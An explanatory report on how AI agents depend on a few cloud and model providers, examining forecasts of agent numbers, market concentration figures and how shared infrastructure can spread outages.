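# Billions of AI agents on a few cloud providers: forecasts, shared points of failure and the spread of outages

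## What AI agents run on and why shared providers are a concern

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal through several steps, using tools such as browsers, databases or payment systems. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent told to keep a hospital ward stocked can read the inventory, compare prices and place an order. Very little of this happens on the hospital's own machines. The agent uses a model that one company runs over the internet, often on a second company's computers, and acts through services that belong to several more. If many agents depend on the same few companies, one fault can stop many of them at once.

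Definitions of an agent vary. An expert group's definition in the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* covers systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed. The group reserves the term "agentic AI" for several such agents working together over longer periods. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, declined to pick a definition and instead set working tests for the 30 products they catalogued. A product had to work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls towards a broad goal without step-by-step instructions, be able to change things on a computer, and cope with unfamiliar tasks. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, add that the user sets the goal but the system works out the means. This matters for outages because the owner of an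 agent may have no complete list in advance of the services it will call.

### One order and the services behind it

Purchasing agents that can handle an order from start to finish, such as when a hospital is running short of intravenous fluid, are still mostly a prospect. The systems in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Building the Intelligent Supply Chain* largely predict shortages and recommend substitutes for staff to approve. An executive at Vizient, a purchasing group for hospitals, expects agents to take on more of the small, unmanaged purchases over the next three to five years. Researchers have already built the basic technology, though.

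The order begins in the agent software. In the prototype from *Resilient Multi-Agent Negotiation for Medical Supply Chains* (2025), the hospital's agent runs in a loop. The software sends the situation to an OpenAI model. If the reply contains a tool request, the software runs the tool and sends the result back to the model. If the reply contains a final decision, the loop ends, and ordinary code checks the decision against fixed limits, such as a ban on negative orders. An order that takes three successive tool calls therefore needs the model four times, once before each tool call and once for the final decision.

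Each of those four trips ends at the model provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it. If the model is unavailable, the loop has nothing to act on. The model can also go wrong while it is running. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a "silent degradation" in which a model keeps answering on time and in the right format while its answers get worse, so monitoring designed to catch outages doesn't detect the problem.

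AI models run in data centres, which often belong to cloud providers, companies that rent out computing, storage and networking. The agent software may well run in a cloud too, perhaps the same one. When part of Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, the outage also affected OpenAI, and a columnist at GeekWire concluded that applications built on AI have a "double exposure" to a handful of model providers and the handful of clouds those providers use.

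The agent also depends on two less visible services, sign-in and the network. The sign-in service confirms the agent's identity and its authority to spend the hospital's money. If it fails, the other services can reject the order even when they are all working normally. The network finds each service and carries traffic to it. It relies on DNS, a lookup system that turns a service's name into a numerical address, and on gateways that spread requests over many machines. A DNS fault affecting a single Amazon database service led to the disruption to patient care described in Digital Health News' *AWS outage causes disruption to patient care across NHS sites*.

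The order then reaches the supplier's own system, which the hospital neither runs nor chose. This last step can fail while everything before it works. *Microsoft disruption exposes risks of relying on single provider* (Kumari, 2026) reported that the Microsoft outage of November 2026 also broke the links from OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to Microsoft 365. An agent that confirmed its orders by Outlook email would have lost access to its mailbox, even if its model was still running.

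Each additional layer an agent depends on adds downtime, even when no providers are shared. If each of the six services the order needs works 99.9 per cent of the time, each is down for about nine hours a year. If their failures are also independent, the whole chain works 0.999⁶ of the time, or about 99.4 per cent, and the purchasing agent is out of action for about 52 hours a year.

### Failing alone and failing together

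A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops everything that depends on it. The model is one if the hospital's agent uses a single provider, but it may not be if a second provider is ready to take over. A shared dependency, such as the sign-in service, is a component that several otherwise separate services rely on, whether or not their users know it. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* describes a hypothetical hospital purchasing agent much like this one and points out that if the same sign-in service controls the agent, the staff's override and the backup application, the three amount to only one safeguard.

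The supply chain makes such overlaps hard to spot. Reed and colleagues trace it from the developer that trains a model, through one or more firms that adapt the model, to the user, and find that no single actor has a complete picture of the system. Healthcare Purchasing News reports that Premier, another American purchasing group, is building its AI platform with Palantir, Databricks and Microsoft's cloud. A hospital that adopts the platform will depend on all three firms, and its staff email may also run on Microsoft's cloud.

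Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Correlation makes backups less effective. Suppose the hospital uses two model providers, each down 0.1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for one millionth of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. But if both providers rent machines in the same data-centre region, and faults in that region cause half of each provider's downtime, both are down at once for at least 0.05 per cent of the time, or more than four hours a year. The hospital is still better off with the second provider, but it is left with no working provider for about 500 times as long as it would be if the failures were independent.

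Agents can also fail together when every system is running. Reed and colleagues treat this as a separate risk, in which agents trained on overlapping data may converge on the same strategy without any agreement between their owners. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, likewise distinguish the failure of one widely used model from the failure of several models together. If every hospital's agent orders the same substitute fluid on the same morning, the supplier runs out even though every computer is working. Spreading agents over more clouds would not fix this problem, so it is best treated separately from outages.

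### Three claims that often travel as one

People who worry about agents and outages usually believe that there will be very many agents, that these agents depend on few providers, and that this concentration makes outages larger or longer. Any of these claims can be true without the others.

Market researchers forecast billions of agents by about 2030. Even if they are right, concentration among providers could fall, for instance if agents came to run on models small enough for a laptop or a hospital's own server. A market can also depend on a few providers when it has hardly any agents, as office email already does. The Microsoft outage of November 2026 affected courts, councils and health services in several countries, and no agent had to be involved.

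The claim about larger outages needs the most care, because "larger" can mean more total time lost or more customers down at once. If a hundred hospitals each run their own server, and each server fails independently for 20 hours a year, together they lose 2,000 hospital-hours. At a typical moment every server is up, and it is rare for more than one or two to be down. If all hundred move to a cloud that fails for only 5 hours a year, they lose 500 hospital-hours, but they are all down at the same time. Concentration has reduced the total time lost but made the worst hour of the year much worse, since a supplier can take telephone orders from one affected hospital but probably not from a hundred. Much of the disagreement about concentration arises because some people are thinking of total time lost and others of the worst hour.

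Outages would become longer through a different mechanism, in which customers still have interrupted tasks to sort out after the provider recovers. In Eurasia Review's hypothetical example, a hospital's agent orders fluid just before the connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives, and the agent's last record still reads "awaiting confirmation" when the cloud comes back. If the agent tries again, the hospital may buy the fluid twice, but if staff halt the agent until they have checked every open order, the hospital waits longer. This problem depends on how people design agents and would occur even if each agent had its own cloud, but concentration adds to it by making thousands of agents resume at the same moment.

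### An older worry about banks and public services

Reed and colleagues list "infrastructure concentration" among the new systemic risks of agentic AI. Critical functions all depend on a small number of cloud and model providers, which they call a single-point-of-failure risk. Microsoft funded the research, so the funding gives no obvious reason to suspect that it exaggerates the danger of large clouds. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), a mathematical monograph, makes the more specific point that adding more agents to a fleet does not dilute its exposure to a model they all share.

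Hacker and colleagues trace the idea of systemic risk to the bank runs of the 1930s, when the failure of local banks set off failures across the financial system. Economists later defined it as the risk that a whole system breaks down, rather than just one of its parts. European financial law was already addressing systemic risk in the 1990s and gave it a much larger place after the 2008 crisis. In a bank run, trouble passes from one bank to the next, whereas a cloud outage can make every customer fail in the same minute, even if they have no dealings with each other.

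That second pattern became a concern for financial regulators once banks had moved their systems to the cloud. Outsourcing rules had required each bank to manage its own suppliers. But a bank can sensibly choose the most reliable cloud provider without being able to see how many of its rivals have chosen the same one. The European Union and Britain have since passed laws that let regulators oversee such suppliers directly. Shelby calls dependence on a few AI models the analogue of this cloud problem, a shared dependency that no single firm can see on its own or remove with its own controls.

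Public services have also come to rely more on single providers. *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage* (Lowden and Pye, 2026) reports that NHS England, which runs the English health service, agreed a five-year deal with Microsoft in 2023 and this year agreed to give Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to half a million clinicians and support staff. Each step was reasonable, and each put more of the service's work on one provider. When Microsoft's systems failed in November 2026, local services fell back on other IT systems or paper records, according to Arab News' *England's health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage*. Northern Ireland buys its IT regionally and does not rely mainly on Microsoft, so the dependence is a procurement choice.

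After Amazon's outage in October 2025, Duffy argued in *You thought Monday's internet outage was bad?* that the harm from outages could grow as firms hand critical tasks to agents and keep fewer people who could do the work by hand. This argument is more about replacing staff than about relying on cloud providers. If an outage stopped the agent that orders a hospital's supplies, experienced buyers could limit the disruption, but a hospital that had let its buyers go would have nobody to call the supplier.

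### Sturdy clouds and old cascades

There are also good reasons to be less concerned about shared providers. Duffy herself calls the big cloud services "remarkably sturdy" for their scale and notes that companies increasingly use more than one. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a blueprint for insuring agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write that the major clouds have proven resilient, though they do not yet say the same of model providers. They also write that most developers of AI applications keep a backup with a different model provider, ready to take over. If so, the failure of one model provider would stop far fewer agents than its market share suggests. But they give no count of these backups, and they say elsewhere that nobody systematically tracks what agents depend on.

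Cascading failures are decades older than agents. In a single stretch of November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the American aviation regulator all had serious breakdowns, and the causes that emerged were updates, patches and software bugs. Microsoft said agents had not caused its outage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). The evidence so far doesn't support blaming agents for the size of today's outages. But these breakdowns do suggest that concentration is risky, since they show how far one ordinary fault at a large provider can spread even before agents have taken over much of the work.

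Evidence on the three claims is uneven. Estimates of the number of agents come from market researchers' forecasts, which rest on assumptions about what firms will buy. Evidence on the number of providers comes from product catalogues, surveys and market shares, although market shares don't indicate who has a working backup. The hardest claim to settle is that concentration makes outages larger or longer. Mathematical models can show that a mechanism is possible, and experiments can show how particular agents behave when a service fails. Outage statistics and accounts of single outages describe real events, but mostly from a time when there were few agents. Regulators, insurers and engineers have had to form judgements anyway, which are also evidence, though weaker.

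## Forecasts of how many agents there will be

The expectation that there will be billions of agents by 2030 comes almost entirely from two market research companies, IDC and Gartner. Gartner's forecast for that year is more than four times IDC's.

### Four numbers from two companies

In a May announcement of new tools for building agents, Microsoft (2025) published IDC's forecast that businesses would have 1.3 billion agents by 2028. A footnote credits the figure to an IDC "snapshot" that Microsoft had sponsored.

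IDC's *Agent Adoption* (2025), published in December 2025 and based on a new forecasting model, projected more than 1 billion "actively deployed" agents worldwide by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. Early in 2026, IDC's Chinese office extended the forecast to 2030, projecting 2.216 billion active agents, up from about 28.6 million in 2025.

IDC has reissued the 2.216 billion figure at least twice since then, in a July 2026 report on "daily active agents" and in a September report with the Chinese server maker Inspur. According to TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026), the September report puts the number of active agents in 2026 at 79.4 million worldwide, including 4.95 million in China. Readers could mistake this one forecast, published three times, for three forecasts that agree.

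The largest forecast is from Gartner (2026), which predicted in September 2026 that more than 10 billion agents "created by people, companies and governments" would clog public services by the end of 2030. The announcement gives no current figure and no method, so little of it can be checked. Exame's *Gartner prevê explosão de agentes de IA nas empresas* (2026) describes a narrower prediction that Gartner made in April. Gartner expected the average company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms, to go from fewer than 15 agents in 2025 to more than 150,000 in 2028.

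All the companies involved have something to gain from high numbers. Microsoft sells tools for building and managing agents, and IT Pro's *Microsoft expects 1.3 billion AI agents to be in operation by 2028* (2025) shows the forecast being used to argue for them. More agents also mean more demand for Inspur's servers. The founder of Baidu, a Chinese technology company, proposed counting daily active agents two months before IDC's report on them. Baidu was showing several agent products at the conference where IDC released that report, according to Wallstreetcn's *From Token to DAA* (2026). IDC and Gartner sell research and advice to firms that want to prepare. *Gartner Predicts AI Agent Sprawl and Outlines Prevention Steps* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Gartner's April prediction came with six steps for keeping agents under control.

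Sponsorship probably raised these forecasts less than this list suggests. Inspur's involvement can't have raised the 2.216 billion figure, because IDC had published it months earlier. The forecast Microsoft paid for looks high beside IDC's later ones, but it was IDC's earliest and may have used a different definition of an agent.

### What counts as one agent

IDC counts only agents that businesses use, and its Chinese office sorts them into four kinds. The first is a feature inside an existing application, such as an assistant built into an accounting program. Staff assemble the second kind on platforms that require little or no programming. The third is a standalone agent that works across several systems, and the fourth is written from scratch for one firm or industry. Built-in features are the most common today, but IDC expects agents assembled by staff to be the most common by 2030.

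Gartner also includes the agents of individuals and governments. Its announcement refers to agents "created", which could include many that nobody uses any more, whereas IDC tries to count those at work on a given day. The two forecasts for 2030 may therefore be compatible. If people create 10 billion agents and abandon most of them, 2.2 billion could still be active.

Short-lived copies complicate the count further. An agent can start copies of itself to work on parts of a task in parallel. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent launches 30 copies every morning to check 30 suppliers' prices, then closes them a minute later. The hospital has one agent without the copies and 31 with them, and it creates almost 11,000 copies a year.

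Definitions matter so much that Gartner and IDC disagree even about 2025. Gartner's figure of fewer than 15 agents at each Fortune 500 company makes fewer than 7,500 at all of them, while IDC estimates 28.6 million worldwide. It isn't plausible that America's largest companies had only one in every 3,800 of the world's business agents, especially since Microsoft reported that 90 per cent of those companies were using its agent-building tool. Gartner must have been counting something much narrower. If its 2028 figure uses a broader definition, part of the predicted ten-thousand-fold increase comes only from a change in what Gartner counts.

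The way forecasters build up their totals adds another uncertainty. In its slides on the "how many agents" question, IDC (2025) starts with the areas of a business that will use agents, then considers the uses within each area and the applications that firms will convert. The slides show applications enhanced by agents rising from 3 per cent of the total in 2025 to 30 per cent in 2027. Errors in such a method multiply, so if each of three factors is a quarter lower than assumed, the total is 58 per cent lower.

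### Checking IDC's arithmetic

An increase from 79.4 million agents in 2026 to 2.216 billion in 2030 is about 28-fold in four years, or about 130 per cent a year. At a steady growth rate, there would be about 420 million agents in 2028, roughly a third of the 1.3 billion that IDC had forecast for that year in research sponsored by Microsoft.

Growth in IDC's model isn't quite steady, though. The count rises by 178 per cent between 2025 and 2026. Forty times the 2025 figure gives 1.14 billion in 2029, which leaves growth of only 94 per cent for the final year. If growth slows gradually between those two rates, the 2028 figure could be above 420 million but would stay below 600 million. IDC has either cut its 2028 forecast by more than half or started counting something else, so the 1.3 billion figure is a poor guide to what it expects today.

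IDC's forecasts of what the agents will do are harder to accept. It projects 217 billion actions a day in 2029, or 217 for each of a billion agents, which is reasonable for software that can run all day. But it also projects that the agents will consume 3.7 trillion "tokens/calls" a day, which is only 17 per action. Tokens and calls are also very different quantities. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, about three-quarters of an English word, and a call is a request to a model or another service.

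Seventeen calls would be plausible, since the hospital order described earlier needed seven (four to the model and three to tools). Seventeen tokens would be implausibly few. They amount to about 13 words, hardly enough to state the product, the quantity and the delivery address. An agent also has to read its instructions and the results of each tool call, so a single action can easily take thousands of tokens.

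The longer series from IDC's Chinese office is even more puzzling. It gives 44 billion tasks and 500 billion tokens for the whole of 2025, or 11 tokens per task. For 2030 it gives 415 trillion tasks and 152,667 "PetaTokens" (a PetaToken is a thousand trillion tokens), or about 368,000 tokens per task. The number of tasks rises smoothly, growing about fivefold between the 2029 and 2030 forecasts, but the number of tokens grows more than 100,000-fold over the same year. The most likely explanation is that the token figures count calls in the earlier years and tokens only in the last.

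IDC has used the unit loosely elsewhere. *China is leading the AI Supercycle* (IT-Online, 2026) reports IDC's forecast of 40,000 trillion "Token calls" for China in 2026, while *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (CnTechPost, 2026) describes the same quantity as token consumption. That is about 110 trillion a day for one country, roughly 30 times what IDC's other forecast implies for all the world's business agents three years later.

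Figures from providers and governments provide an independent check. In October 2025 Google's chief executive said that its models were processing 7 billion tokens a minute through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach them (Storyboard18, *Sundar Pichai hails Google-parent Alphabet's first $100 billion quarter*, 2025). At that rate, Google processed as many tokens in 71 minutes as IDC attributes to all business agents in all of 2025. A year later the rate had reached 32 billion a minute, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*. The table converts these and the other figures to tokens a day.

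| Period | What is counted | Trillion tokens a day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | All business agents, estimate | 0.0014 | IDC |
| October 2025 | Google's models, through the API | 10 | Storyboard18 |
| March 2026 | All AI use in China | 140 | CnTechPost |
| Third-quarter results, 2026 | Google's models, through the API | 46 | AdExchanger |
| 2029 | All business agents, forecast | 3.7 | IDC |
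| 2030 | All business agents, forecast | 418,000 | IDC |

Google's API volume includes chatbots, translation and other uses besides agents. But if agents account for at least a twelfth of it, Google's agent traffic in 2026 exceeds IDC's forecast for the whole world in 2029. China's total has also kept rising, and in July 2026 a spokesperson for the national statistics bureau put it at several hundred trillion tokens a day, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*.

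The 2030 forecast may instead be too high. It is about 9,000 times Google's latest API volume, which grew 4.6-fold in the past year. Four more years at that pace would multiply Google's volume by about 440. IDC's agent counts for different years are at least consistent with one another, and they may turn out to be right. But its token figures are no use for estimating the load on model providers. The providers' own reports are a much better guide.

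### What firms have adopted so far

IDC's surveys appear to show a sudden jump in the use of agents between March and July 2026. IDC surveyed about 1,000 enterprises in November 2025 and about 1,000 in March 2026. *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026) reports that around half the enterprises in each survey were still evaluating or piloting agents. Between 21 and 29 per cent were using them in production across several business areas. Yet in the same survey series, 95.4 per cent of enterprises had deployed agents by July 2026, in 11 workflows on average, according to the South African trade site IT-Online.

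Much of the jump probably comes from a difference in what was asked. A firm with one agent answering IT queries has deployed agents, but it isn't using them across several business areas. In a separate IDC survey of 1,146 business leaders about use in several departments, the figures were 46 per cent for firms with 1,000 to 4,999 employees and 40 per cent for larger ones. That still suggests a rapid rise compared with March, though the questions and samples differ.

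These surveys cover whether firms use agents and for what, so they can't confirm a forecast of how many agents there will be. In April 2026, IDC wrote that agents would number in the billions by 2029, but also that most enterprise adoption "remains early and uneven" (Whalen, 2026, *IDC Highlights New AI Research at Directions 2026*).

Enterprises in the July survey budgeted close to $118,000 a month for running models, or about $1.4 million a year. IDC forecasts that supplying tokens to agents worldwide will cost just over $68 billion in 2029, which equals the current budgets of about 48,000 such firms. A customer's budget differs from a provider's cost of delivering the service, and large firms spend more than small ones. Still, the comparison suggests that IDC's forecast of the load could be too low even if its forecast of the number of agents is too high.

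In May 2025 Microsoft reported that customers had created more than a million custom agents in one quarter, 130 per cent more than in the quarter before. More than 230,000 organisations had used its main tool for building them. The figures show strong interest, but the total includes any agents that people made and soon stopped using.

In September 2024 Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, said it aimed to have a billion agents on its Agentforce product by the end of 2025. If IDC's estimate of 28.6 million active business agents worldwide is roughly right, Salesforce can't have reached more than about 3 per cent of its target with agents in active use. This is a reason to discount vendors' targets, though the number of agents could still grow rapidly from a small base.

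The number of agents is hard to estimate from website traffic. One agent comparing hotel prices can visit thousands of pages, while one checking invoices inside a company's own system may visit none. A rise in automated visits therefore shows more load on websites, but not necessarily more agents.

### Personal and purchasing agents

Personal agents, which IDC's totals leave out, could eventually outnumber business agents. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI introduced Dots, assistants that keep working while their users are away. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reported that OpenAI said at the launch that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. If one in ten of them had a Dot, there would be 120 million Dots, more than IDC's estimate of active business agents for 2026.

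For now the number is bound to be much smaller. OpenAI first offered Dots only to subscribers on its Pro and Business Premium plans, according to 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). Competition may push prices down. Hospodářské noviny's *20 novinek od OpenAI* (2026) describes Dots as OpenAI's answer to Meta's Muse and xAI's Grok Bot.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted in 2024 that there would one day be more AI agents than people. Gartner's forecast of 10 billion agents would fulfil that prediction by 2030, when the world is likely to have about 8.5 billion people. That number is conceivable, since a billion people with ten agents each would be enough. But the count depends heavily on how companies design their products. OpenAI could give each of its weekly users an agent in one software update, which would raise the worldwide count about sixteenfold even if nobody used the new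 agents.

Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2028 agents would act as intermediaries in 90 per cent of purchases between businesses, worth more than $15 trillion. Perilli's slides suggest that this would require rapid change. In a December 2025 survey of 992 enterprises, only 19 per cent were investing in agents for procurement, compared with 60 per cent for IT.

Gartner could still be right if it counts any involvement by an agent. An agent that compares three quotations before a manager signs the order is an intermediary, and so is one that chooses the supplier and pays. The term is just as ambiguous for household shopping agents, some of which only suggest a kettle while others buy it.

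### Load, permissions and the importance of the task

The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of how much an outage would disrupt, partly because agents differ enormously in how much load they put on a provider. IDC expects the world's 2,000 largest companies to use ten times as many agents by 2027 but to generate a thousand times as many tokens and calls, so the average agent would put a hundred times as much load on the systems it uses. IDC's Chinese office forecasts that tasks per agent will rise from about 4 a day in 2025 to about 510 in 2030. The token figures in these forecasts are unreliable, as shown above, but the upward trend is believable because agents are taking on longer work.

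Load uses up the capacity of a provider's data centres, and heavy use has at times led Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict access to their models, according to Gartner's remarks in InfoCom's *Η Gartner βλέπει εκρηκτική αύξηση των AI agents στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026). A heavier load also makes it harder to restart a failing service while agents keep sending it requests. Much of the load can come from a few customers. A slide from an OpenAI event, described in HackerNoon's *Who's Used One Trillion Plus OpenAI Tokens?*, listed 30 customers that had each used more than a trillion tokens. HackerNoon publishes contributors' posts, so this is weaker evidence than a company's accounts. If the list is right, a provider could lose a large share of its traffic when a handful of customers leave, or regain it suddenly when they all return at once.

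Exame argues that an agent that can change customer records or move financial information needs stricter control than an application that only summarises documents. The difference also matters in an outage, because an agent that only summarises leaves no half-finished actions like the unconfirmed fluid order described earlier. A forecast of how many agents will be able to spend money or change records without approval would be more useful here than any of the totals above.

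A task's importance depends very little on how many agents do it. IDC expects bespoke agents to remain the rarest of its four kinds but to do much of the most valuable and sensitive work. A hospital might have 400 agents drafting letters and one ordering intravenous fluid. Losing the letter-drafting agents for an afternoon would be a nuisance, but losing the ordering agent could affect patients if stocks were low and nobody noticed. In InfoCom's report, Gartner says that agents in critical processes will need to be as dependable as servers, and that firms may have to spread them over several models and computing suppliers.

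The strongest reason to care about the number of agents is that more agents can mean more work to recover from an outage. If a company has 150,000 agents, as Gartner predicts for the average Fortune 500 firm, and an outage leaves 1 per cent of them with an unfinished action, staff have 1,500 cases to check. At ten minutes each, that takes 250 hours. But a company whose agents only draft and summarise would have almost nothing to check, even with ten times as many.

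## Data on which companies the agents depend on

American businesses buy most of their AI models from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The cloud market is less concentrated, with three large providers and many small ones. But the market shares for models and cloud services come from different kinds of data. Company names also don't reliably show who depends on whom, because rival AI companies rent computers from the same suppliers and sometimes from one another.

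### Cloud providers

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates that customers spent $167.7 billion on rented computing, storage and software platforms in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon took 26 per cent of it, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) lists the next five as Oracle and Alibaba with 4 per cent each, SpaceX with 3 per cent, and CoreWeave and Anthropic with 2 per cent each. Synergy also names twelve companies with about 1 per cent each.

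Economists often summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal companies score 10 × 10², or 1,000. For the cloud market the sum is:

26² + 19² + 16² + 4² + 4² + 3² + 2² + 2² + (12 × 1²) = 1,354

These companies hold 88 per cent of the market. Even if the rest belonged to companies with 2 per cent each, they would add only 24 points to the index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives about 7.4, so the market is roughly as concentrated as one with seven or eight equal companies. The index is also relevant to shared failures because, divided by 10,000, it gives the probability that two randomly chosen dollars of spending go to the same provider, about 14 per cent here.

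Concentration has fallen slightly over the past year. In the third quarter of 2025 the three largest providers had market shares of 29, 20 and 13 per cent, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Those shares contributed 1,410 points to the index, compared with 1,293 now. Amazon's share fell while Google's rose, and the combined share of the three fell from 63 to 61 per cent.

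Other analysts get different shares. For the same quarter of 2025, the research firm Omdia gave Amazon 32 per cent, Microsoft 22 per cent and Google 11 per cent, according to Computer Weekly's *Global cloud infrastructure spending hits $102.6bn in Q3 2025*. ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026) cites a Gartner estimate of about 37 per cent for Amazon, reported in August 2025. A year-to-year change of two or three points therefore means little unless both figures come from the same analyst's series.

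All these figures measure spending, so a dollar spent on storing old films counts as much as a dollar spent on running a hospital's purchasing agent. Synergy attributes only about a third of the market to AI-specific services. It also counts Anthropic and OpenAI as separate cloud providers because they sell access to their platforms. Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon and Google, so counting it separately makes the market look less concentrated than it is.

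### The owners of AI chips

The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch measures capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, based on how many operations each chip can perform per second. It estimates ownership from chip makers' sales, company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and warns that it can't trace every buyer. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google is the largest owner, with about a quarter of the capacity sold since 2022.

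Much of this capacity is not used to run agents. Meta had no cloud business when Epoch AI described its *AI Chip Owners* data, and both Meta and Google use many chips to choose advertisements and other content. Model providers also use a large part of their capacity for research. Anthropic spent at most 27 per cent of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A failure at a data centre used only for training might delay the next model but would not stop any agents.

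AI companies often use chips that other companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100s (range 1.3 to 2.2 million) and Anthropic's at about 1.2 million (0.8 to 1.7 million). The two companies owned very little of this capacity.

### The models that businesses pay for

The best current data on business customers comes from Ramp (2026), an American corporate card and bill payment company. Ramp examines payments by more than 85,000 American firms and counts a firm as using a provider in any month it paid that provider. This avoids the vague questions that make surveys hard to compare, but it misses free accounts, and Ramp's customers may not be typical of American businesses.

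In October 2026, 44.8 per cent of these firms paid Anthropic, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI and 6.3 per cent paid SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). The Anthropic and OpenAI shares add up to 85.4 per cent, but only 56.8 per cent of firms paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 per cent, half of those paying for AI, must have paid both companies. Earlier in the year, the share paying both was 16 per cent, up from 8 per cent a year before, according to *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026).

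A firm that pays two providers has a second account but may not have a working backup. Kharazian suggests that engineers may prefer one model while the sales team uses another. In that case, the failure of either provider stops part of the firm, and nobody has set up the other provider to take over.

Ramp also measures tokens for a smaller group of firms that use its product for managing AI costs. In the week ending 23 October, Anthropic supplied 59.8 per cent of their tokens, OpenAI 37.2 per cent, xAI (now part of SpaceX) 1.5 per cent and Google 1.3 per cent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for these shares is about 4,960, which means that two randomly chosen tokens come from the same provider about half the time. A market split evenly between two companies would have an index of 5,000.

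Token volume is a better guide to load than spending is. Anthropic's share of spending rose by 9.2 percentage points in the month to 23 October, but its share of tokens rose by only 3.7 points. OpenAI's average price had fallen by 42 per cent, so much of the rise in Anthropic's share of spending came from that price cut and not from customers moving their work.

The token shares don't represent the whole market. Ramp says the sample doesn't represent all AI spending by its customers, and Google's share is probably too low, given the volumes Google has reported. The biggest spenders also dominate any total. Kharazian finds that 1 per cent of businesses bring in 80 per cent of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms on Ramp, and that engineering teams account for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. The shares therefore describe programmers at technology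 companies much better than they describe hospital purchasing.

### The models inside agent products

The AI Agent Index covers 30 agent products: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. Staufer and colleagues selected them from 95 candidates, which they found with the help of AI search tools and checked against the tests of autonomy described earlier. They kept products that ordinary users could set up and that had either many searches or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or prominent in AI safety initiatives. Seven researchers then recorded 45 facts about each product, using only public information up to the end of 2025.

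At most about 25 of the 30 products in the index rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so its conclusion that nearly all of them do is a little strong. Five come from Chinese companies, and Chinese developers run their own models, according to the index. Outside China, only the model providers had their own models, and everyone else mainly used GPT, Claude or Gemini.

Nine of the 30 products let users choose among several providers, and most of these nine are business platforms. HubSpot's agent builder, by contrast, picks the model automatically and supports only OpenAI's models. A firm that uses it to build a customer-service agent therefore depends on OpenAI, even if OpenAI never bills the firm directly.

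The index counts products, so an agent with a hundred million users counts as much as one with ten thousand. It leaves out agents built for a single field, including tools that only write code, and agents that companies use only internally. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The researchers didn't test what happens when a provider fails, and an agent that lets users choose a model from a menu may not switch to another one automatically during an outage.

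A list of providers can be ambiguous. The coding tool Cursor, for example, works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and also has its own models, which is why Ramp lists Cursor among the providers. Having several providers makes the tool more reliable if a programmer can move a task from Claude to GPT when Claude fails. But a task that needs one model to plan the work and another to check it stops if either model fails.

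### Rivals on the same computers

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis owned by SpaceX. SpaceX also owns Grok, a direct rival of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic said the deal gave it more than 300 megawatts of capacity, and The Next Web's *Anthropic raises Claude Code and Opus API rate limits* put the number of Nvidia chips at over 220,000. If each chip had the computing power of one H100, together they would equal almost a fifth of Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025.

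SpaceX had struggled to use Colossus 1 for Grok. It had trouble with delays on the links to two other campuses more than ten miles away, and the building contained a mixture of chip generations, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), states that the contract also covers capacity at Colossus II, where SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model. A power failure at Colossus II could affect both companies, so a firm that keeps Grok as a backup for Claude may have less protection than it expects.

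Epoch AI notes that Google also rents computing capacity from SpaceX, so three competing families of models have some connection to SpaceX. They would not necessarily all fail together, since they may occupy separate buildings and each has capacity elsewhere.

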